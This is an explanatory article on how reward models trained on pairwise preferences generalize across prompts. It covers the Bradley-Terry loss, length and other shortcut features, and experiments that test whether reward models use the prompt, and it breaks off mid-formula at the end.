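# How reward models generalize a pairwise preference beyond the context it was given in

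## What does a pairwise preference tell a reward model, and what does it leave open?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response to a prompt is. It learns from human or AI judgments that one response is better than another to the same prompt. Developers of large language models rely on reward models because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer.

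Reward models are best known for their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, now called the *policy*, so that its responses earn high scores. In this last step, the reward model scores new responses, many of them to prompts that no annotator saw. It must therefore apply some rule learned from the judged cases, and those cases usually fit more than one rule.

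### Collecting preference pairs

The basic unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose a user asks, "How do vaccines work?" One response explains in two sentences that a vaccine shows the immune system a harmless piece of a germ, so the body reacts faster to the real germ. The other covers antibodies, memory cells and booster doses in four paragraphs. An annotator picks the longer response, so the dataset marks it as chosen and the shorter one as rejected.

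Developers collect preference pairs in several ways. In an early Anthropic interface, a worker talked with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes. Chat products sometimes show users two replies and let them pick the better one. In a longer conversation, the annotator usually judges only the last reply, and the earlier turns become part of the prompt. Developers can also create pairs without an annotator, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

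Many projects also ask annotators how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes that most of these projects then keep only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of the preference in training, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Other projects ask for rankings. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

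The chosen response in a pair may still be a bad one. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the winner is only the less wrong of the two. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports that about 80% of the winning responses in the UltraFeedback dataset came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The labels can also be mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and warns that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which two annotators who saw the same pair agreed only about 65% of the time.

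### Turning choices into scores

The standard way to get from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* gives the form that reward models use:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

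Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. The difference inside the brackets is the *reward gap*. With a gap of 0, either response is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 2, the first response is preferred about 88% of the time, and with a gap of 4, about 98%.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. For each pair in training, they run the model once on the prompt with the chosen response and once on the prompt with the rejected one. Training minimizes the loss −log sigmoid(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is about 2.13 when the rejected response leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2. *From Approximation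 to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since training never compares responses to different prompts. An answer about vaccines that scores 3.1 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about cooking that scores 1.4.

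The formula also relies on assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and the annotator's identity doesn't matter. It also notes that real preferences often violate these assumptions. When two annotators choose differently, each for good reasons, the formula treats their disagreement as noise around a single true score.

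The formula lets the score r(x, y) depend on the prompt x in any way, so a reward model could in principle reward length for one prompt and penalize it for another. If a trained model rewards length for every prompt, the cause lies in the data and the training process, which may make that rule easier to learn than one that depends on the prompt.

### Kinds of reward model and their uses

A *scalar* reward model outputs a number. A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes its judgment, typically a choice between two responses or a grade on a short scale. An *implicit* reward model is a policy trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer. Its reward for a response is how much more probable training has made that response. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) gives direct preference optimization (DPO) as the example of an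 implicit reward model.

Apart from reinforcement learning, a common use of the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers also filter data by score, for instance by dropping low-scoring examples from a training set. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also names automated evaluation and, increasingly, the control of AI agents as uses.

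The arbitrary constant cancels in best-of-N sampling, where all the candidates answer the same prompt, but not in a filter that applies one cut-off to every prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns reward models for generated images, recommends scalar scores for thresholding on the grounds that they are absolute assessments of quality. They are absolute in form, but pairwise training provides no evidence about how scores for different prompts should compare.

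Reinforcement learning is even more demanding, because it changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of how accurately reward models pick the better response, was a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was necessary but not enough, because the result also depended on the training set-up.

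### One choice, several rules

A pairwise preference records which response an annotator chose, but not why. If an annotator picks the longer of two answers about vaccines, several explanations would fully account for the choice. Longer answers may be better in general, or only when the user wants an explanation. The longer answer may have been more accurate, or the annotator may have pictured a beginner who needed the background.

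They differ on another prompt, "What is the boiling point of water?" A short response might be "100 °C at sea level", and a long one might have three paragraphs on vapour pressure and the history of the Celsius scale, along with the false claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain.

| Rule that fits the vaccine choice | Verdict on the boiling-point prompt |
|---|---|
| Longer is better | The long response |
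| Longer is better for explanations | None: the user asked for a fact, so length does not count |
| The more accurate answer is better | The short response |
| A beginner needs the background | Depends on who is asking, which the prompt does not reveal |

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats an ideal score as a weighted sum of qualities, and observes that the label records which response won but not which qualities decided it or how much each one counted. If there are two qualities, length with weight *a* and accuracy with weight *b*, and the longer vaccine answer leads by one unit on each, the reward gap is *a* + *b*. On the boiling-point prompt, the long response leads by one unit on length and trails by one on accuracy, so the gap is *a* − *b*. The training loss on the vaccine pair depends only on *a* + *b*, so it cannot determine *a* − *b*.

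Of three possible reward models, one puts all its weight on length (a = 2, b = 0), one splits the weight evenly (a = 1, b = 1), and one puts it all on accuracy (a = 0, b = 2). All three have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13 on the vaccine pair, so training does not favor one over another. On the boiling-point pair, their gaps are 2, 0 and −2, so their predicted chances that the long response wins are 88%, 50% and 12%.

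More pairs like the vaccine pair would not help. A pair in which the longer answer is less accurate would separate length from accuracy. But separating "longer is better" from "longer is better for explanations" requires pairs from prompts that don't ask for an explanation, because the two rules agree on every prompt that does.

Real datasets are far more varied than one pair. PRISM, one of the two that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, contains about 57,900 pairs from roughly 1,400 users. That variety rules out many candidate rules, but more than one may still fit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives early evidence of this. Its 25 reward models performed almost equally well on data like their training data but disagreed once the data changed. They disagreed most when their underlying language models had been pretrained from different random seeds, a difference unrelated to anyone's preferences.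 The experiment did not isolate length or any other single property, so it shows that the annotations fit more than one rule, but not which rules the models learned.

### What a preference can depend on

The *context* of a preference is everything the right choice may depend on: the prompt, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the earlier conversation, and the user's unstated situation and aims. Pitis and colleagues add context to the Bradley-Terry formula by making the value of a response depend on the user's intent, which the prompt only partly describes. An annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess the rest. A *hidden context* is a circumstance that shaped the choice but is missing from the data.

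A *context-conditional rule* is a learned preference whose strength or direction changes with the context, such as "longer is better for explanations". A *context-free rule* is a learned preference for some property of the response in any context, such as "longer is better". *Spurious transfer* occurs when a reward model applies a preference that was right in its original context to a context where it is wrong, such as when it favours the rambling answer about boiling water because annotators liked full answers about vaccines.

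The clearest sign that a preference depends on context is a *preference reversal*, in which the better of two fixed responses changes when the context changes. Pitis and colleagues constructed thousands of these. In one, the prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response focuses on nutrition and history, the other on the economics of the pizza business. The first is better for a student finishing a project for a nutrition class, and the second is better for someone preparing for a business competition. The dataset also gives each context as a *criterion*, a written statement of what should count as better in that case. The criteria here are verified nutritional and historical facts for the student and economic impact on the food industry for the competitor.

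A reward model's score can be split into two parts. The *prompt-free reward* is the part that depends on the response alone, and the *prompt-related reward* is the remainder. A flat bonus for length belongs to the prompt-free part. A rule that holds across contexts may still contribute to the prompt-related part, because applying it can require the prompt. For example, "prefer the accurate answer" applies to every factual question, but a reward model can't tell whether "100 °C" is accurate without reading the question.

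### Which preferences ought to travel

The accuracy example also shows that wide transfer is not an error in itself. A reward model that learns from the vaccine pair to favour accurate answers generalizes correctly when it favours the accurate answer about boiling water.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls a value judgment basic if it is "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances", and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues borrow this distinction and think that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons put to annotators call for non-basic judgments. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor, and to an etiquette question on where the user lives.

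A preference about length is clearly non-basic. A preference for honesty is perhaps the best candidate for a basic one, though dishonesty still has to be defined carefully. A user who asks for a story about a con artist wants the character's lies to be convincing, and a model that writes them hasn't deceived anyone. A reward model should learn a context-free rule for a basic preference, but for a non-basic one that rule is right only while the circumstances stay the same.

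A preference pair does not record whether the judgment behind it applies everywhere or only in that context. An annotator who picks the longer of two answers about vaccines may believe that accuracy always matters and that length matters for this question, and make a single choice based on both beliefs. A reward model trained on that choice can mistake a general rule for a context-specific one, or the reverse. It would make the first mistake if it learned to favour accuracy in answers about vaccines but ignore it in answers about boiling water.

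## Why can training produce a rule that ignores the context?

The training loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The formula doesn't require that rise to depend on the prompt. A reward model can therefore do well in training with a rule about responses alone, as long as the data rarely contradict it.

### Lowering the loss without the prompt

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how rarely responses repeat. There are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so a given pair usually occurs once, with one prompt. Imagine a dataset of 50,000 pairs in which all 100,000 responses are different. A lookup table that ignores the prompt and scores every chosen response 2 and every rejected response −2 has a reward gap of 4 on each pair and a loss of about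 0.02, which is close to perfect.

A table of scores for the training responses can't score new ones, but a neural network can, using features they share with the training responses, such as length, tone or accuracy. *ResponseRank* (2025) contrasts this with the classical use of the Bradley-Terry formula on a fixed set of items, such as the players in a chess league. If chains of wins link every player to every other, the results determine all the players' strengths up to one shared constant. Preference data rarely contain such chains, because most responses are compared with only one other. The network instead links pairs through the features it relies on, so those features determine how far a preference generalizes.

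Two patterns in the training data can penalize a rule that ignores the prompt. The same two responses may appear with two different prompts and opposite labels. More often, different responses that share a feature win with one kind of prompt and lose with another, as when long answers win for explanations and lose for quick facts. If a dataset has few cases of either kind, ignoring the prompt adds little to the training loss.

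### The part of the score that training leaves free

A reward model can use the prompt to lower the loss only by changing the gap between the two responses' rewards. An offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels in the gap. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such an offset also leaves the best policy unchanged in the usual form of reinforcement learning, which limits how far the policy may drift from its starting point. The prompt-free reward depends only on the response, so it does change the gap and can lower the loss.

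The prompt therefore helps only when it changes how much some feature of the response counts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give conciseness as an example. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the effect of conciseness depends on the type of task. A reward model can learn to use length earlier than the type of task, because length can help predict which of two responses won even without the prompt, while knowing only that the user asked for a summary does not.

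Pairwise training doesn't determine the offset that a reward model adds to every score for a prompt, but in practice the offset isn't arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. They then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts. For three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the kept responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the offsets had carried useful information about which prompts had better responses. That information presumably came from the underlying language model rather than from the preference labels.

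### When quality and artifact coincide

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue formally in *RRM* that preference data may fail to distinguish a preference that depends on the prompt from one that doesn't. They assume that two quantities account for the label. The *contextual signal* S measures how much better one response fits the prompt. The *context-free artifact* A measures differences that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. A preference for longer answers whatever the prompt belongs to A, but a preference for long answers to requests for explanations belongs to S, because applying it requires knowing the prompt.

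Their Proposition 3.1 is that ordinary training can't always tell whether A influences the label. The proof needs only one case in which it can't. Leaving out the noise terms, suppose the chance that the first response wins is sigmoid(β_s S + β_a A + α), where β_s and β_a are the weights on the two quantities and α is a constant. If β_a = 0, the artifact has no influence. Now suppose that S and A are perfectly correlated in the data, so that A = kS + m for some positive k. Then

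β_s S + α = (β_s − k) S + A + (α − m).

The left side gives the artifact a weight of 0, and the right side gives it a weight of 1. Both sides are equal for every pair in the data, so they produce the same predictions and the same loss, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this.

Suppose k = 2, β_s = 3 and both constants are 0. One reward model computes 3S and another computes S + A. On a training pair with S = 1 and A = 2, both models give a gap of 3 and predict a 95% chance that the first response wins. On a new pair, the first response might be longer but worse for the prompt, with S = −1 and A = 2. The first model then gives a gap of −3 and predicts a 5% chance that the first response wins, while the second gives a gap of 1 and predicts a 73% chance.

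The proposition assumes perfect correlation, an extreme case that real datasets need not satisfy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which the data identify the right preferences. Every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of occurring, and no unrecorded trait of the annotator may influence both the prompts and the choices. If a combination is merely rare, enough data would still identify the right preferences, but a real dataset may be too small.

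They tested this on UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data. They then tested each reward model on new pairs from the same distribution and on pairs where the two scores were negatively correlated.

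| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose, accuracy fell by less than 2 points on familiar data and by almost 7 on the changed data. The correlation doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns, which is already 5 points when the correlation is zero. The third row is close to ordinary conditions, since the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. However, neither truthfulness nor instruction-following is a context-free artifact, so the experiment is evidence about correlated features in general.

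A reward model can fit the data well and still learn an artifact of how annotators judge. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who attend to only part of what matters and otherwise fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly. The fitted scores then rank a pair incorrectly whenever the default outweighs the quality difference the annotators noticed.

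### How much a conditional rule gains

When the correlation is partial, the loss favours a rule that depends on the context. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. In 800 of them the prompt asks for an explanation, and the longer response wins 90% of the time. In the other 200 the prompt asks for a quick fact, and the longer response wins 20% of the time.

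The longer response wins 720 explanation pairs and 40 quick-fact pairs, or 760 of the 1,000 pairs. The best rule that uses only length gives the longer response a 76% chance of winning in every context. Its accuracy is 76%, and its average loss is −0.76 ln 0.76 − 0.24 ln 0.24 = 0.551. A rule that also uses context gives the longer response a 90% chance for explanations and a 20% chance for quick facts. It gets 720 explanation pairs and 160 quick-fact pairs right, for an accuracy of 88% and an average loss of 0.360. If quick facts make up only 2% of the data, most of that advantage disappears.

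| Share of quick facts | Rule | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Length only | 76% | 0.551 |
| 20% | Context-conditional | 88% | 0.360 |
| 2% | Length only | 88.6% | 0.355 |
| 2% | Context-conditional | 89.8% | 0.329 |

The training objective rewards the conditional rule only in proportion to how often preferences differ between contexts. When quick facts become ten times rarer, the rule's gain in accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 1.2, and its reduction in loss shrinks from 0.191 to 0.026.

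For quick facts, the length-only rule now also gives the longer response an 88.6% chance of winning, up from 76%, though the true figure is still 20%. A test set with the same mix of prompts would barely show the problem, because the rule's overall accuracy is only 1.2 points below the best possible. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term *reward misidentification* for outcomes like this, where the learned reward has a low test error but a policy that optimizes it performs badly.

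Mao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real text. They built two datasets from SHP, an open preference dataset, and trained a reward model on each, starting from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first dataset, the longer response won 80% of the pairs. On those pairs, the prompt-free part of the reward gap grew much faster than the prompt-related part. The prompt-free part fell on the other pairs, as one would expect if the model was learning to favour length.

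The second dataset reversed preferences explicitly. Each pair appeared once in its original form and once with the labels swapped and an added instruction to make the answer as long or as short as possible, whichever justified the swap. No rule that ignores the prompt can exceed 50% accuracy on such data. The prompt-free part still dominated the reward gaps, but it now favoured the responses that had originally lost. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. The experiment used one small model, and the split into two parts relies on an additive formula that may not suit every reward model. Still, the result suggests that frequent disagreement between contexts favours learning the conditional rule but does not guarantee it.

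### Why the simpler feature tends to come first

Real datasets favour length less than the example does. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from 2024 in which the longer response wins 56–63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. Yet in reward models trained on those datasets, reward correlates strongly with length. An optimal length-only rule would reproduce the imbalance in the data without enlarging it. The paper therefore attributes the bias to both the data and the learning process.

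*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, *shortcut learning*. A network learns to rely on an easy feature that predicts the labels in its training data, such as the background of a photograph, and fails when that feature no longer predicts the right answer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to reward models, where the shortcuts are verbosity, an agreeable tone and flattery of the user.

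Their formal treatment aims for a reward that does not change with such features. That is too strict for length, since a user who asks for an explanation may have good reason to prefer the longer answer. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification* allows for this by noting that a variable may be causal in one context but not in another. In the vaccine example, the error would be dropping the condition, though ignoring length altogether would be a different error.

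Experiments show that small networks can rely on an easy feature and ignore a harder one that also predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on images made of two blocks, a handwritten digit and a photograph of an object, where either block was enough to predict the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit and ignored the photograph, even though a network trained on photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

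One explanation, from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), is that once a network classifies an example correctly with one feature, that example contributes little to learning any other. When a reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair's influence is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong response. That probability is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.12 when the right response's reward is higher by 2, and 0.02 when it is higher by 4. If length alone produces a gap of 4, the pair has lost about 96% of its influence on everything else the model might learn, including how to use the prompt.

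Noisy labels keep the starvation from being complete. In the 800/200 example, suppose training has reached the best length-only rule. Each pair where the longer response won then pulls towards length with a strength of 0.24, and each pair where it lost pulls against length with a strength of 0.76. For explanations, the net pull is 720 × 0.24 − 80 × 0.76 = 112 towards length, and for quick facts it is 112 against. These pulls cancel for a feature that records only length, but they add up for a feature that combines length with prompt type. With 2% quick facts, each side's pull is only about 14, so training still pushes towards the conditional rule, but much more weakly.

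How easily a network can form such a combined feature also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which image models relied more on a feature with a linear relation to the label than on a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation. A preference for longer responses to some prompts and shorter responses to others is nonlinear in this sense.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) turns this trade-off into a quantitative theory. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, measured as the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct the rule's errors. A complex rule gives a shorter total description than a simple one once the bits it saves per example, multiplied by the number of examples, exceed the extra bits needed to state it.

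In the example, the conditional rule saves 0.275 bits per pair when quick facts are 20% of the data and 0.038 bits when they are 2%. If stating the condition took 100 extra bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, the savings would offset them after about 360 pairs in the first case and about 2,600 in the second.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits whose colour was an unreliable clue to the label. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. More data did not always help, because with enough of it the networks switched from the digit's shape to small watermarks that revealed each image's source, which were more predictive but less dependable. By analogy, a large preference dataset could teach a reward model conditions peculiar to that dataset, such as the habits of one group of annotators.

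### Explicit and implicit reward models

The design of a reward model affects which features it picks up. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the standard scalar reward model, which they call *explicit*, with the implicit kind that DPO produces. The two can share the same language model, data and loss. Earlier work had found that implicit reward models tend to generalize worse, and they looked for the cause.

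They calculated how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of an unseen response. Write h for the internal state, a list of numbers that represents a prompt and response together. If only the final layer of an explicit reward model changes, then

change in score = (h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)) × a positive factor.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The unseen response gains reward if its state is more similar to the chosen response's state than to the rejected one's.

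This equation shows how a preference between vaccine answers could affect the scores of answers about boiling water. Suppose the state has one entry for length and one for how well the response suits the request, and the longer vaccine answer is higher by 1 on both. The long, rambling boiling-point answer is higher by 1 on length but lower by 1 on suitability. The training step changes the gap between the boiling-point answers' scores in proportion to (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0, so nothing transfers. If differences in length are three times as large in the state, the result is (3 × 3) + (1 × −1) = 8, and the rambling answer's score rises relative to the other's. A preference therefore transfers most readily through the features the language model represents most strongly.

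For an implicit reward model, the change in a response's score also depends on its exact tokens (words or word pieces). Raising the score of a chosen response can lower the score of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses and fixed internal states. Implicit and explicit models both fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on responses whose tokens it never saw in training. The explicit model can rank such responses correctly if the internal states are well organized.

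In a matching experiment, the researchers asked whether a speaker agreed with various statements and always marked agreement as the better response. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this perfectly, but when the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%. The researchers also trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The explicit models did better when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, while the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to math or code.

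Razin and colleagues ruled out the rival explanation that implicit reward models must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They used a puzzle where the goal is to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but could not produce any.

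The study concerns changes in the wording of responses, and is weaker evidence about changes in the prompt. In the agreement experiment, the correct rule did not depend on context, since the agreeing response was preferred whatever the statement was. The explicit models scored perfectly, so they carried this rule over to new wording, but a model that ignored the prompt could have earned the same score.

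Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three reward model architectures on a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which each pair has labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They told the models which of the two aims applied. One architecture added the aim to the input. Another had a separate output for each aim, and a third also had training that discouraged it from encoding which type of prompt it was reading. When each aim occurred with only one type of prompt in training, neither change made up for the missing combinations, and all three models scored below 55% on them. When the training data included some of those combinations, the separate outputs helped, and the additional training helped further.

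### What pretraining changes

These results show that a prompt-blind rule can fit the data and is sometimes easier to learn, but not how often large pretrained language models learn one. Marty and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on small images, and Razin and colleagues' proof covers one-token responses. A large language model has learned a lot about prompts before reward model training begins, so it may need only a few examples to learn that length suits explanations better than quick facts.

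Marty and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining teaches a model part of what a complex rule requires, so the model needs less data to adopt that rule. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarizes earlier evidence that fits this view. A feature's influence on a pretrained model depends on how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data. It is still unclear whether reward models can extract a response's fit to the prompt as easily as its length.

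*GRAM* (2025) argues that standard pretraining and fine-tuning do not teach a model to judge how well a response matches its input. This seems too strong, since a model that has learned to answer prompts must have learned something about which answers suit them. GRAM's remedy is to train the model to write two responses to each input before training it on any preferences, which is close to ordinary instruction training.

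A reward model's preferences also come partly from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained from different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and found that they still differed systematically in the values they favoured. The same annotations can therefore lead to different rules, depending on the base model.

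Fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour beyond the intended context even when the model has a broad understanding of language. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a language model on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts moved its answers to the right on unrelated political topics. This was not a reward model, but reward models learn through the same kind of update. Mao and colleagues found more direct evidence in an eight-billion-parameter reward model. When they replaced the correct prompts with other prompts, the reward gaps between paired responses stayed centred on their original values.

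## Do reward models change their ranking when the prompt changes?

A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank two responses the same way whatever the user had asked. Researchers check for this by changing the prompt while keeping the responses fixed. Some swap in a prompt unrelated to either response. Others change the request so that the worse response becomes the better one. The experiments with unrelated prompts have produced seemingly contradictory results.

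### Swapping in the wrong prompt

Mao and colleagues took response pairs from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, and replaced each prompt with a random one from the same dataset. The gaps between the model's scores for the two responses stayed centred on their original values.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski seem to have run the same test and got the opposite result. They used six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters to score 1,038 responses from HelpSteer2, an open dataset of human-rated responses. Each model scored each response with its own prompt and with four random prompts from the dataset. The response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores 88% of the time for the weakest model and 99% of the time for the best ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

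Random prompts are easy to tell apart, so another test used three related tasks that a language model wrote for each prompt. The original prompt still ranked first for 94–97% of responses, compared with 25% by chance.

Some prompts might raise the score of any response, which would inflate these figures. To check, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then beat the random ones only 19–21% of the time, which is chance level. Against the related tasks, two of the six models still favoured the original prompt more often than chance (43% and 47%), so part of their success in that comparison came from the prompt alone. Otherwise, the models were responding to the match between prompt and response.

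The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Mao and colleagues compared two responses under one prompt, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared several prompts for one response. Suppose a reward model gives the long answer about vaccines a score of 3 and the short one a score of 1. If we replace the prompt with a request for a pancake recipe, both answers are off topic and their scores fall by 5, to −2 and −4. The model passes the matching test perfectly because each answer scores higher with its own prompt. But the long answer still leads by 2, so changing the prompt hasn't affected the ranking.

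Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's statistical breakdown of the scores found that whether a response was paired with its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. A reward model can therefore be very good at detecting irrelevant answers and still rank relevant ones by their length.

Their training experiments also suggest that the two abilities are separate. They trained small reward models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and others to predict each response's rating. Among the larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, both kinds picked the better of two responses about equally often (75% and 74%). But pairing a response with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 2.0 standard deviations in the Bradley-Terry models and by 2.75 in the others. A pairwise loss never compares the same response under two prompts, so it doesn't directly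 train a model to penalize a response that doesn't match its prompt.

### How much of the ranking survives a wrong prompt

The pancake example assumes that both scores fall by the same amount. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report how far real models depart from this. They measured the slope of a model's scores against human ratings of helpfulness, comparing responses to the same prompt. A slope of 0.5 means that a response rated one standard deviation more helpful scores half a standard deviation higher. If a wrong prompt lowered all the scores equally, the slope would stay the same.

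The table gives the slopes on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four rated responses to each prompt. The "similar" prompts are the wrong prompts that share the most distinctive words with the original.

| Reward model | Original prompt | Random wrong prompts | Similar wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
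| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.17 |

With random prompts, the first three models kept between a third and a half of their original slope. They still tended to favour the responses that people had rated higher, even though the original question had been replaced. The other three models tended to favour the responses that people had rated lower, which could not happen if they ranked responses without using the prompt. One possible reason is that when the question changes, a thorough answer to the original is more obviously off topic than a vague one.

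DPA and ArmoRM, the two models with the largest surviving slopes, had trained on HelpSteer ratings. They may have learned which features raters tended to like in HelpSteer responses, and such features still raise the score when the prompt is wrong. On HelpSteer2, whose use in their training is undocumented, both kept less than a third of their slope. Tulu-3 is an exception because it kept about three quarters of its slope on HelpSteer2 (0.23 of 0.30) without having trained on either dataset. It also reacted least to wrong prompts in the matching test.

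Mao and colleagues also used training pairs, so their result may overstate how little the prompt matters for responses the model has never seen. Their result also concerns the average gap, which can stay the same while some prompts widen the gap and others narrow it.

The slopes are also limited, because they measure only the part of a ranking that agrees with human ratings. A bonus for length that stayed the same under every prompt would affect the slope only to the extent that raters liked longer responses.

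Many reward models compute the score at a special marker at the end of the text, so results of this kind also depend on whether the marker is included. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the penalty for a random wrong prompt fell from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. A tester who formats the input wrongly could easily conclude that a model ignores prompts.

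### Choosing prompts that could change the answer

A more basic problem with random prompts is that neither ranking of the responses is correct. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, for example, two answers about vaccines are both useless. An unchanged gap between their scores shows that the model's preference comes from the responses, but it isn't a mistake that would matter in practice.

The formal definition of the prompt-free reward in Mao and colleagues takes account of this. It weights each prompt by how likely that prompt is to have produced the two responses, so a pancake recipe counts for almost nothing. The prompt-free part of a reward gap is then the number d for which

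average of sigmoid(gap − d) over the weighted prompts = 1/2.

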